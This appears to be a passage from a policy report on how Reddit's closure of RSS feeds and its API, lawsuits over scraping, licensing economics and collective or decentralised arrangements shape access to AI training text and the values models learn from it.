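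After that, developers must either run their apps on Devvit, Reddit's platform for outside developers, or have a written agreement with the company.

Reddit also plans to become a "primarily logged-in" site, starting with tests outside the United States in the last quarter of 2026 (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*). People without accounts will still see the homepage and any page they reach through a search engine or shared link, but Reddit hasn't decided what else to show them. Members won't have to give their real names. The change could affect most of the audience, since nearly 59% of daily users were logged out in the third quarter (Oberoi, 2026, *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it*).

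Huffman's reasons for the change were a better experience for users, more advertising revenue and protection from scraping. Reddit says most unauthorised scraping targets pages visible without logging in. Downes (2026), in *Reddit Blamed Scrapers for Killing RSS*, thinks advertising is the real reason for closing the feeds. Jeff Johnson, a software developer quoted by Tsai (2026), in *Reddit to Remove RSS*, points out that Reddit was already limiting how fast software could fetch the feeds and could have tightened those limits.

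Advertising alone could justify the login requirement. Logged-in and app users make up roughly 41% of Reddit's daily audience but bring in over 80% of its ad revenue, so each is worth nearly six times as much as a logged-out visitor. If Reddit shut out everyone without an account, it would break even once about 17% of those visitors signed up and brought in as much ad revenue as existing members. New members would probably be less active, so the real threshold is higher. Reddit's stated concern about scraping may still be sincere, since a login requirement can both limit scraping and raise ad revenue.

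### Moderators, researchers and small developers

Many moderators follow their forums through RSS or run helper programs that use the API. One told Reddit that RSS was "the only way I find out about posts" in some forums (Constantin, 2026, *Reddit is killing RSS feeds on 13 November, blaming AI scraping*). Reddit offers moderators an app that sends alerts to the chat services Discord or Slack, but it told everyone else that "there is no replacement".

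More than 14,000 apps and bots have registered to move to Devvit. Reddit pays $1,000 for each eligible app that completes the move, from a $1 million fund that can cover at most 1,000 apps, or about 7% of those registered. Reddit is also limiting Automod, a tool that applies rules written by a forum's moderators. New forums and those that have never used Automod can no longer use it to remove, filter or approve posts, and must rely on Reddit's newer tools.

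These changes slightly strengthen the gatekeeper view, because Reddit will own the platform that runs moderators' software and can decide what that software may do.

Baker and Kadiyala released software that records Reddit posts before moderators remove them, but it depends on Reddit's API. From March 2027, researchers who want to study moderation this way will need an agreement with Reddit. Huffman says Reddit still supplies data to universities, but the company could refuse a project that criticizes it or attach conditions.

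The closures also make it harder to find out what models learned from Reddit. Waight and colleagues could test whether commercial models had memorised state media because they had their own copies of the articles. Outsiders can't run the same test on recent Reddit posts without copies of them.

Small software companies are losing access even though they don't train models on the posts. The Iconfactory (2026), which makes the feed-reading app Tapestry, advised its users to delete or disable their Reddit feeds. Johnson said he would leave Reddit and close the forum where he supports his product. Feedly, a larger feed reader, uses the API and expects to keep working, presumably because it has or expects an agreement.

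### How much of the web carries restrictions

Reddit was one of many sites to restrict crawling. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains that supply AI training datasets such as C4, a filtered copy of Common Crawl from 2019. In the year from 2023 to 2024, robots.txt files closed off at least 5% of C4's text, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

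Restrictions then spread further among reputable sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that almost 60% of them barred at least one AI crawler by May 2025, up from 23% in September 2023. Only 9.1% of misinformation sites did. These figures count sites rather than text, and a site that bars one crawler may admit others, so they don't measure how much reputable text has become unavailable. But a developer that obeys robots.txt and can't pay for licences will find relatively more misinformation in the text it can collect.

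The effect on what models can do has been small so far. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 1.5 billion weights trained with and without text from sites that had opted out of AI crawling. As of January 2025, leaving that text out had almost no effect on the models' general knowledge, though excluding major publishers did hurt their performance in biomedicine. This is good evidence that a developer can respect opt-outs and still build a capable small model. We can infer little about values from it, because a model can keep its test scores while losing the point of view of the excluded sites.

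### The legal power to exclude

Copyright gives Reddit little power over scrapers because its users own their posts. US courts have also accepted some training as fair use. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. The same week, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* because the authors suing it hadn't shown enough harm to the market for their books. He suggested that other authors might win with better evidence.

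Both judges refused to count lost fees for training licences as harm. If other courts follow them, signing licences will weaken the fair use defence less than Lemley and Noti-Victor fear. But in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, decided that February, another federal judge counted harm to the potential market for AI training data, and rejected fair use for a legal search tool that competed with the company whose text it had copied.

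Because Alsup distinguished between bought and pirated books, how a developer obtains text matters a great deal. Platforms can use two other kinds of law to control access to text they don't own.

Requiring a login to read pages would give Reddit a stronger contract claim against scrapers, as well as a technical barrier. A person who logs in has accepted the site's terms, but a program that reads public pages may not have. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge held that Meta's terms didn't forbid a scraping company from collecting public pages while logged out.

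Reddit's suit against Anthropic tests this approach. It alleges that Anthropic's bots visited the site more than 100,000 times without permission to collect training text for Claude. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to a state court in San Francisco. She held that each of Reddit's five claims involved more than copying, such as breaking the conditions of access or interfering with privacy promises to users. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, this matters because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, not to breach of contract.

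Thompson also wrote that Anthropic was "contractually bound" by Reddit's user agreement. That statement rests on allegations that Anthropic has yet to answer on the merits, and her order decides only which court hears the case. Another federal judge had taken a less favourable view of such claims in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), holding that copyright law overrode X's attempt to stop a company from copying and selling public posts.

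The other kind is anti-circumvention law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted work, and the ban can apply even if the copying itself would be lawful. In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and three data companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, for collecting its posts from Google's search results. Reddit alleges that they bypassed SearchGuard, a system Google uses to tell human users from software.

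In July 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan largely refused to dismiss Reddit's case against SerpApi, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. He dismissed three of Reddit's six claims but kept the central ones, about bypassing SearchGuard and providing tools to do so. Reddit can also proceed against Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026).

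Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, objects that Reddit neither owns the posts nor runs the pages that SerpApi scraped. He sees such scraping lawsuits as attempts to charge for access to the open web that shut out ordinary people as well as AI companies.

Google has so far done worse than Reddit with its suit against SerpApi over Google's own SearchGuard barrier. A California judge dismissed the suit in July because Google hadn't plausibly alleged that SearchGuard operated with the authority of the copyright owners whose work appears in Google's search results, according to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*. The judge dismissed an amended version in November but did not rule that scraping is lawful, as Schwartz (2026) stressed in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*.

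| Case | Main issue | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit v. Anthropic | Contract and other state-law claims | In California state court since March 2026, with no ruling on the merits |
| Reddit v. SerpApi, Perplexity and others | Bypassing SearchGuard | Continuing after the July 2026 ruling, and SerpApi has countersued |
| Google v. SerpApi | Bypassing SearchGuard | Dismissed twice, with a deadline of 30 November 2026 to amend again |

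The second case was still active in November, when Perplexity gave up trying to use a law firm that had once represented Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

If Reddit wins against Anthropic, other platforms could use their terms of service to forbid training on text they don't own. Small developers would probably be the first to comply, because they can't afford years of litigation.

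### Why a platform can charge for text it could share freely

Reddit can supply its posts to one more developer at almost no cost and without taking any text away from Google. Supplying every developer that values the posts at all would be efficient, but a seller can earn more by leaving some out.

Suppose three developers value a year's access at $80 million, $60 million and $5 million. If Reddit must set one price, it earns most at $60 million, because two developers then pay a total of $120 million. A price of $5 million would attract all three but raise only $15 million. The smallest developer therefore goes without, even though supplying it would cost Reddit almost nothing. With private contracts, Reddit can avoid this by charging each developer a different amount, as long as negotiating with the smallest doesn't cost more than that developer would pay.

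Jones and Tonetti (2020) found a related problem when they modeled a whole economy in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*. Firms that own data may hoard it for fear that a rival would use it to replace them, even when wider use would make people better off.

A platform also has far more bargaining power than its contributors because it can withhold all their posts at once. Let *s* be the share of the platform's posts that a developer can get, and suppose that this share is worth

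100 × *s*^0.1

million dollars a year to the developer. The small exponent is an assumption. It means that the first posts teach a model much more than later ones do.

| Share of posts the developer gets | Value to the developer |
|---|---|
| 1% | $63 million |
| 10% | $79 million |
| 50% | $93 million |
| 100% | $100 million |

According to Fischer, Reddit has more than 27 billion posts and comments. In this example, removing one post or comment would cost the developer about 0.04 cents. If every contributor bargained alone over that loss, together they could demand about $10 million. The platform can threaten to withhold everything, which would cost the developer $100 million.

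By the same arithmetic, Reddit has a reason to close even minor routes to its text. If a developer can still collect a tenth of the posts through feeds or search results, it gets $79 million of value free and would pay at most $21 million for the rest. Hobbyists' feeds may therefore matter to Reddit commercially even if few developers use them. But the formula treats posts as interchangeable, and a developer that wants a live feed or posts on a rare disease would get less from a random tenth than the formula implies.

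An established developer may also pay for an exclusive contract to keep a rival out. Suppose it would earn $100 million if it alone had the text. If a rival had the text too, competition would lower prices, and the established developer would earn $55 million and the rival $25 million. The rival would pay up to $25 million for access, while the established developer would pay up to $45 million to prevent it. In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*, a paper about patents, Gilbert and Newbery (1982) set out the general condition that the established firm outbids the newcomer if it would earn more alone than the two firms would earn in total when competing.

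This depends on the text being hard to replace. If the rival could earn $22 million using other text, it would pay only $3 million for access. The established developer would gain little from exclusivity because it would face a competitor anyway. If exclusivity raised its profit by only $2 million, the rival would outbid it.

The known licences for AI training are mostly non-exclusive, but search engines' access to Reddit is more worrying. SerpApi alleges in its countersuit that since July 2024 Reddit has served Google a robots.txt file that permits crawling and everyone else one that forbids it. *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Bing, DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Qwant could no longer index new Reddit conversations. Mojeek's chief executive said Reddit was "killing everything for search but Google".

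SerpApi sells scraped search results, so it has an interest in this argument. But Microsoft confirmed that Bing stopped crawling Reddit, and a consultancy's test found the two different files. The claim that this amounts to illegal monopolisation remains unproved. Reddit told The Verge in 2024 that the block was unrelated to its Google contract. Whatever Reddit's motive, a chatbot that relies on a smaller search engine can't find recent Reddit threads as easily as Gemini can.

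### What developers can use instead

Many developers don't need Reddit's permission for older posts because they already have copies. If Reddit's users keep adding about 4.4 billion posts and comments a year, a complete copy made today would still hold 86% of the total after one year and 67% after three. By the formula above, the three-year-old copy would keep about 96% of its training value. Real archives have gaps, but the calculation suggests that closing off the site will weaken general training only slowly.

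An old copy can't show users what people said this week about a new medicine, so the closures restrict retrieval much more than pretraining.

Synthetic text, written by language models, can replace some human writing and make a developer less dependent on platforms. But it may pass on the values of the model that wrote it, as WildChat's conversations probably did. A start-up that replaces Reddit's posts with text from another company's model could compete on price and still offer the public much the same opinions as that model.

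Developers can also use open datasets. Olmo 3 shows that a non-profit can build a capable model mostly from freely available web text, so developers don't need a platform licence to enter the field.

At the top of the market, the cost of computing is a larger barrier than licensing fees. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $52 billion on buildings and equipment in 2024, and Reddit's $60 million fee was about 0.1% of that. A company that could afford to compete with Google on computing could also afford to license one forum.

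For a smaller developer, a licence can cost more than the computing used to train a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run for its V3 model, released in late 2024, at $5.6 million. A licence at Google's price would have cost nearly 11 times as much. The $5.6 million excludes staff, earlier experiments and chip purchases, and a small developer might negotiate a lower fee. Still, as training gets cheaper, a fixed licence fee becomes a larger part of the cost of entering the market.

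Platform licences are thus a weak explanation for why so few companies build the most powerful models, but a better one for why few chatbots can offer recent discussion from real people.

### Google's power over sellers

Reddit can refuse a start-up at almost no cost, but if it blocks Google's crawler, it also disappears from Google's search results.

A simple bargaining model shows how much this can lower the price. Let *G* be what Google would lose without Reddit's posts and *L* what Reddit would lose if it disappeared from Google's search results. If Google pays *P*, it gains *G* − *P* from the deal and Reddit gains *P* + *L*. If they split the gains equally, then

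*P* = (*G* − *L*) / 2.

Suppose *G* is $300 million a year and *L* is $180 million. Google would then pay $60 million. If Reddit could withhold its text from AI and still appear in search, *L* would be zero and the price would rise to $150 million. If *L* reached $300 million, Reddit would supply its text for free.

Nobody outside the companies knows the real values, but *L* could be large. Logged-out visitors bring in less than 20% of what Reddit earns from its audience. Based on advertising revenue of $847 million in the third quarter of 2026, their share is up to about $680 million a year, or 11 times Google's reported fee. That figure includes some visitors who don't come from Google, but it leaves out revenue from people who find Reddit through search and later become members.

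Reddit's position improves as *L* falls. The drop in search visitors has already reduced *L*, and the login requirement could reduce it further, whether or not Huffman intended that. Heer thinks Google built a vast data set and then took away people's reason for contributing to it.

OpenAI doesn't control a comparable share of Reddit's visitors, so it has less to threaten Reddit with. Most publishers are in a weaker position than Reddit because they rely more on search and have fewer logged-in readers. US antitrust law hasn't helped them much so far. *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims* (Montti, 2026) reported in October that a federal court had rejected claims against Google even though it accepted that publishers had been harmed. A small newspaper that gets most of its readers from Google can hardly refuse to supply its articles, let alone set conditions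 on what Google's models learn from them.

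## Can decentralised arrangements spread the influence?

A small newspaper that can't refuse Google by itself might do better alongside thousands of others. A forum user who dislikes Reddit's contracts might join a union, or move to a network that no company owns. Publishers, non-profits and researchers have built or proposed several arrangements of this kind. Their effect on model values depends on four questions:

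- Can the people who write the text refuse a use of it?
- Do they share in decisions about it?
- Do models learn from or quote a wider range of people as a result?
- Can the arrangement supply text on the scale developers need?

### Terms that a crawler can read

With robots.txt, a website's owner can only admit a crawler or ask it to stay out. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard published in December 2025, also lets the owner attach terms. These can vary by use, type of user and country, according to *The RSL 1.0 Standard*, a submission to a House of Lords inquiry by RSL Collective, the non-profit behind the standard. An owner could let universities train on a site for free, charge companies for the same use and refuse AI summaries to everyone, while keeping the site in ordinary search results.

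More than 1,500 publishers, technology companies and other organisations, including Reddit, Quora and Stack Overflow, had announced their support for the RSL standard by January 2026. The RSL Collective claims in *RSL AI Licensing 1.0 Now an Official Industry Standard* (2025) that these supporters account for most of the high-quality American web pages that AI systems rely on. But endorsing a standard requires almost nothing of a publisher, and the terms have little effect if developers ignore them. CJR reported that no major AI company had committed to honouring RSL as of October 2025.

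RSL also lets whoever runs a site choose the licensing terms. If Reddit publishes terms, a user who replies to someone's request for advice can't set different terms for that reply.

Creative Commons, the non-profit that writes widely used free copyright licences, persuaded RSL's designers to add a "contribution" option. Its *Integrating Choices in Open Standards* (2025) describes this as a good-faith payment, or help in kind, to support the material or the wider ecosystem. Creative Commons had also planned a set of signals for authors to tell developers their preferences, and had hoped that shared norms would lead developers to respect them. Its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) reports that its community objected that preferences without enforcement don't meaningfully shift power. Creative Commons also concedes there that its existing licences' conditions often don't apply to AI training, and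 that many people read such a licence as permission to train. It is now developing other tools.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has made slow progress on a common vocabulary for AI usage preferences. Its working group moved its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026, according to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. Minutes of a March 2026 meeting show that the group had dropped many contentious terms and was trying to finish a minimal version (IETF, 2026). One worry was that a site that opted out of AI training might also disappear from search results, since nearly all search now uses AI. The April draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), includes a warning that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus. By July, the IETF listed the companion draft on attaching preferences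 to web pages as expired.

Even a successful standard could make training text less representative, because people who opt out differ from people who don't. Suppose a developer starts with 100 reputable sites and 10 misinformation sites, and obeys opt-outs. At the May 2025 rates, almost 60% of the reputable sites and 9.1% of the misinformation sites would opt out, leaving about 40 and 9. Misinformation sites' share would rise from 9% to about 18%. Licensing terms could bring back some of the reputable sites, but only for developers that accept the terms and pay.

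Opt-outs may do little for individuals either. Jurcys and Fenwick cite critics who think opt-outs mostly help large rights holders enforce their existing rights.

### Licensing as a group

On 12 November 2026, the RSL Collective became the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC) and announced its first licensee, Yahoo, which will use members' content in its AI search tool, Scout. More than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms took part in the launch, according to a press release quoted in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026). Yahoo pays a blanket fee for access to the whole collection. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that the fee depends on revenue and that the percentage rises as the licensee grows. The collective's co-founder, Doug Leeds, would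 not say how much Yahoo pays.

Charging a share of revenue addresses much of the complaint that licences keep small developers out. Mather Economics, a firm that analyses publishing businesses, estimated that collective licences could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. No developer is known to have agreed to such terms, but even at 35%, a start-up with $5 million in revenue would owe $1.75 million, while a licence to Reddit alone would cost it $60 million at Google's reported price.

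The collective divides the money partly by how much a tool uses each publisher's content and partly by whether the tool credits the publisher. A publisher whose article the tool uses only to check a fact might get less than one whose election results it displays and credits, according to Guaglione's article, quoted in Deck (2026).

Payment by use rewards publishers that are already popular. In the British audit of AI news answers, on average, the leading outlet received 34% of each tool's links to publishers. If one of 3,000 members took 34% of a $1 million pool, it would get $340,000 and the rest would average $220 each.

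The collective could spread payments more evenly by paying each publisher in proportion to the square root of how often its work is used. A publisher with 10,000 uses would then earn 10 times as much as one with 100 uses, rather than 100 times as much. But the larger publisher could increase its payment tenfold by splitting itself into 100 sites with 100 uses each, so the collective would have to check who owns each site. Setting aside a fixed part of the fee for local or minority-language outlets would be simpler, though someone would have to choose the outlets.

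Other news organisations are working together on rules rather than a joint licence. SPUR, a coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news, gained more than 40 new members in October 2026, including The New York Times, AFP and The Economist (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*).

Reddit has backed RSL since September 2025 while keeping its own contracts with Google and OpenAI. CJR quotes the journalist María Garcia as saying that even publishers with existing deals see value in standardised prices. Reddit could bargain separately with the largest developers and use RSL's common terms for everyone else. Its support for RSL does not show that it wants a more open site. RSL takes its basic design from RSS, but Reddit shut its own RSS feeds the day after the ILC launched.

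CJR compares the model to ASCAP and BMI, the American bodies that license music. Songwriters can join ASCAP themselves, whereas the ILC's announced supporters are mostly companies that publish or host other people's work. News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025) describes one common form of collective licensing, in which members assign their rights to an organisation that then licenses them as if it were the owner. Reddit could not assign the copyright in posts its users own.

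### Charging each crawler

Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, handles traffic for more than 20% of the web. In July 2025 it began testing Pay Per Crawl, which lets site owners give each AI crawler free access, charge it a set price or block it. When a site charges, crawlers that haven't agreed to pay get a "payment required" response, and Cloudflare collects payment from the rest. Because requests pass through its network, Cloudflare can block crawlers that ignore robots.txt. It also began blocking AI training crawlers by default on new sites, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*.

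A charge for each page costs the most for developers that collect widely and filter later. At a tenth of a cent each, the documents that Olmo 3's developers started with would have cost about $253 million, and the team discarded 96% of them. A price that seems trivial to a publisher could make an open pretraining collection too expensive for a non-profit.

Cloudflare has since concluded that crawling is a poor measure of value, because an AI tool may fetch a page once and cite it thousands of times. PPC Land's *Cloudflare ties AI payouts to citations as 50% of crawls waste* describes two trials announced in July 2026. Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their content appears in its search results, while You.com lets AI agents buy a single item when they need it. Neither company's prices are public. Both trials concern search, so neither pays for the use of content in training.

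Ceramic also shows publishers which queries led to their pages. A site that is paid each time its pages appear could use that information to write pages that match what AI systems search for, which would give the developer's users and ranking software more influence over what publishers produce.

The main gap in this system is still Google, which uses one crawler for both search and AI training. Weiss and colleagues say most other leading AI companies use separate crawlers. Google also supplies about 88% of sites' referral visits. Cloudflare estimates that Google can reach about twice as much information as other leading AI companies because so few site owners risk blocking it. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling crawlers, so it has an interest in this comparison, but Reddit's negotiations with Google show the same problem.

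### Networks that no company can sell

Mastodon, a social network similar to X, runs on thousands of servers whose operators set their own rules and exchange posts with one another. Lemmy works the same way but hosts forums like Reddit's. The company behind Bluesky runs most of its network, but it publishes a protocol that lets others host accounts and read a live stream of every public post. Nobody can sell exclusive access to any of these networks, because anyone can copy what people post.

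For the same reason, contributors can do little to keep their posts out of AI training. In July 2025, mastodon.social, the largest Mastodon server, adopted terms that forbid scraping for AI training. Those terms don't bind the operators of other servers, which hold copies of many of the same posts. In November 2024, Bluesky said it had no plans to train generative AI on its users' posts. Later that month, an employee of the AI company Hugging Face published a dataset of a million Bluesky posts. He removed it after users complained, and other people then published larger ones. Bluesky has since proposed settings that would let users say whether they accept uses such as AI training, but the settings would work only if developers chose to honour them.

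Mastodon and Bluesky spread moderators' power. A Mastodon user who dislikes a server's rules can move to another and take her followers along. Bluesky's users can subscribe to independent moderation services that label or hide posts for their subscribers only. A post that one service hides usually stays in the public stream, so a developer that copies the stream still receives it and can choose whose labels to apply. Bluesky's system therefore shifts some influence over training text from moderators to the developer.

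Bluesky, Mastodon and Lemmy are too small to replace Reddit. Bluesky had about 40 million registered accounts in late 2025. Mastodon had fewer than a million monthly active users and Lemmy had tens of thousands, whereas Reddit has 130 million daily users. Their users are also unusual. Mastodon and Lemmy have many technical users, and Bluesky's American users include more Democrats than Republicans. But the networks will be valuable to researchers once Reddit's public API closes, because anyone can record posts on them before moderators act.

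### Cooperatives, trusts and unions

The members of a data cooperative own it and vote on its rules. Jia and colleagues give the example of MIDATA, a Swiss health-data cooperative whose members choose which research projects may use their records. In a data trust, trustees control the data and have a legal duty to act in the members' interests. A data union bargains for its members, much as a trade union does.

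In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked people to read phrases aloud in te reo Māori. About 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition for the language. It declined to give them to outside companies and wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which requires any use to benefit Māori people.

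Te Hiku's refusal protected its volunteers' recordings, but a community cannot withhold recordings that others have already published. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech model partly on 1,381 hours of Māori audio from the internet, more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded.

Still, a collective might have the most influence over a model in a small language. Text in such languages is scarce, which magnifies the influence of state media and would do the same for a community's own collection. A few thousand Māori speakers could write a significant part of a model's training text in their language, which a similar number of English speakers could not do.

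Reddit's users have tried to pool their data too. In 2024 the start-up Vana helped set up a group whose members requested their own data from Reddit, uploaded it and voted on its use. About 140,000 people contributed. Reddit accused Vana of exploiting its export system and blocked the forum where people discussed the project. Vana's co-founder, Anna Kazlauskas, and co-author Oderinwale concede in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that data unions remain at an early stage.

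The members would have little bargaining power with a developer that already had the rest of Reddit's comments. If all 140,000 wrote as much as Reddit's average monthly commenter, they would account for about 1.4% of comments. Under the earlier formula for valuing a share of Reddit's posts, their comments would be worth about $65 million a year to a developer with no other Reddit text, but only about $140,000, or $1 per member, to one that already had the other 98.6%.

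A union would therefore have to offer its members' posts itself and also stop Reddit from selling them. It can't stop Reddit from selling old posts, because the user agreement makes Reddit's licence irrevocable. It could ask members to stop posting, but by the same formula, a developer that lost even half of all posts would lose only 7% of their value. A strike would have more effect on subjects that few people write about, or where the developer needs this week's discussion.

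Jurcys and Fenwick suggest that software could make organising easier. They imagine AI agents that negotiate access, credit and payment for each creator, under legal and institutional supervision to stop the agents from colluding or working against each other. This would make millions of small contracts practical, but an agent bargaining over one person's posts would have no more leverage than that person. The agents would have to act together, which would require rules about who decides for the group.

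### Free text with a paid delivery service

Anyone may copy Wikipedia's text for free, provided they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. But the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts it, also sells a service, Wikimedia Enterprise, to companies that want fast, reliable and well-structured delivery. Google became one of the first customers in 2022. In January 2026 the foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among its partners.

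A developer that can't afford Wikimedia's paid service can still get the same text, though less quickly and conveniently. Because Wikimedia has no exclusive text to withhold, this largely avoids the problem of a platform earning more by leaving small buyers out. But the service brings in little revenue, roughly 2% of the foundation's income in the 2023–24 financial year.

Wikipedia's editors can't refuse commercial use, because they accept the free licence whenever they save a change. But they control the articles through public discussion and elected roles, so they have more say over the text than Reddit's voters have over the site's rules. The Wikimedia Foundation's staff negotiate the contracts. The service delivers material in more than 300 languages, but most editors are men. An encyclopedia's neutral tone also can't replace ordinary people's advice and arguments.

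Reddit could do something similar by leaving old posts open and charging for its live feed. It would lose some bargaining power and probably some advertising revenue, so it has little reason to do this voluntarily.

### Openly licensed training sets

In 2025, researchers led by the non-profit EleutherAI released the Common Pile, about eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. They used it to train two models with 7 billion weights each, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The models performed about as well as the same-sized versions of Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2, which had similar computing budgets. Like Olmo 3, they needed no platform licence, though even the longer training run used less than a seventh as much text as Llama 3.

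A collection like this is a poor sample of current opinion. Its public-domain books reflect the judgements of people who wrote a century or more ago. Its conversations come largely from Stack Exchange, software projects on GitHub and chat channels for users of the Ubuntu operating system, so it contains far more advice about software than about family relationships. A model trained only on openly licensed text would avoid Reddit's influence but would be influenced more by programmers and by novelists of the past.

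The Swiss developers of Apertus, an open model released in 2025, tried to respect refusals on a larger scale. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens and applied websites' recent opt-outs to copies of their pages from earlier years. This gives website owners an unusually strong right to refuse, because most developers feel free to use pages they already hold. Forum users benefit only if the forum's owner opts out for them.

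Open collections can also weaken platforms that the collections' developers never deal with. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call these collections a competitive floor, because no AI developer will pay a platform more than the value its text adds to what is already free.

### Modules that can leave a model

Once a model has trained on a forum in the ordinary way, nobody can cleanly remove the forum's influence. FlexOlmo, a 2025 method from the Allen Institute for AI and its collaborators, keeps each source's influence in a separate part of the model. Every data owner starts from the same public model and trains an additional module on private text, without sharing the text. The developers then join the modules into one model.

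In simplified form, if *E*₀ is the output of the public module for a given word and *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on are the outputs of the owners' modules, the combined model uses

*w*₀*E*₀ + *w*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*E*₂ + …,

where the weights *w* change from word to word and add up to 1. If the owner of the second source withdraws, the developer sets *w*₂ to zero and rescales the others. This requires no retraining.

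The researchers tested models with up to 37 billion weights on 31 tasks. Adding the owners' modules improved on the public model's results by 41% on average. Seven specialised collections, including one of Reddit posts, stood in for private sources.

The method could therefore help measure influence as well as limit it. Researchers could ask such a model whether to lend money to a brother, then switch off the Reddit module and ask again. A change in the answer would show some of the forum's effect without the need to train two models from scratch. The comparison would miss anything the public module had learned from copies of Reddit posts elsewhere, and post-training might hide a difference.

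The right to withdraw also has limits. It belongs to whoever trains the module, which would be Reddit rather than its users. A developer could also save the model's answers before a source withdraws and train a successor on them. A contract could forbid this, but the data owner would struggle to detect a breach.

### An exchange that prices data by its effect

Jia and colleagues found revenue sharing in only six of 73 deals. They propose a three-part Equitable Data-Value Exchange that would let small contributors sell data directly to developers.

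A matching system would take a developer's task, such as answering medical questions, and look for combinations of datasets that help with it. It would train small models on samples to predict how much the full datasets would help. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that a buyer can't judge data without seeing it but can copy whatever it sees. A matching system might ease this problem if the exchange ran the tests and revealed only the scores.

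The second part would record where each piece of data came from and how developers used it. Such records are often missing. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% lacked some licence information, and more than half of the licences given contained errors.

The third part would set a price from the predicted benefit and divide the payment among the contributors. It could be divided using the Shapley value, which is the average of what a contributor adds across every order in which the contributors could have joined. Suppose two similar forums would each raise a model's score by 10 points alone but by only 11 together. Whichever joins first adds 10 and the other adds 1, so each has a Shapley value of 5.5.

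The same example illustrates the objection that prices would collapse. If a point is worth $1 million to the developer and the forums compete, the developer can threaten to drop either one and lose only one point, so each forum gets about $1 million. If the forums bargain together, they can ask for up to $11 million and split it equally. Jia and colleagues therefore want contributors to form temporary unions around each task, but they admit that prices may still fall for data that is truly easy to replace.

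Calculating exact shares is also impractical. With 30 contributors there are over a billion possible groups to evaluate, and a forum has millions of contributors, so the exchange would have to rely on estimates. Contributors might also learn to write whatever scores well on the test.

The choice of task affects model values more than the division of money does. If a developer pays for better mathematics scores, a village's views on family duty are worth nothing to it. Jia and colleagues reply that a dataset that seems redundant on its own may make a combination of datasets more representative. That helps only if the test, which the buyer chooses, rewards representation. Jia and colleagues present no working version or pilot, so it is unclear whether the exchange would attract either side.

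### How the arrangements compare

In the table, "contributors" means the people who write the text. The entries are judgements from the evidence above.

| Arrangement | Can contributors refuse? | Do they share in decisions? | Does it widen the range of voices? | Can it reach the scale developers need? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSL and similar terms | Only if they own the site | Rarely | Uncertain, as opt-outs skew what remains | Yes, if developers obey |
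| Collective licence (ILC) | Publishers can, forum users can't | Publishers do, forum users don't | Somewhat, by including small publishers | Large supply, one announced licensee |
| Charging crawlers | Only if they own the site | Rarely | Uncertain | For search, but costly for pretraining |
| Mastodon, Lemmy, Bluesky | Barely | Yes, by choosing servers or moderation services | A little | Not yet |
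| Cooperatives, trusts and unions | Yes, for unpublished data | Yes | Yes, especially in small languages | For specialised models |
| Wikimedia's paid service | No | On articles, not contracts | Across languages, but within one style | Yes, for reference text |
| Open training sets | Rarely, once they grant a licence | Rarely | Little everyday conversation | For small models |
| Withdrawable modules | Through the data owner | Through the data owner | Possibly | Untested on the largest models |
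| Proposed exchange | Yes, in principle | Through unions | Only if buyers pay for it | Nobody has built it |

No arrangement does well on all four questions. Those that give contributors the most control are small, and those with the most text mostly give control to site owners. A developer could combine several, for example by licensing news through a collective, taking reference text from Wikipedia and adding modules from language communities. The developer would still lack a large body of everyday English conversation whose authors had any say in its use.

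### Who would control the new bodies?

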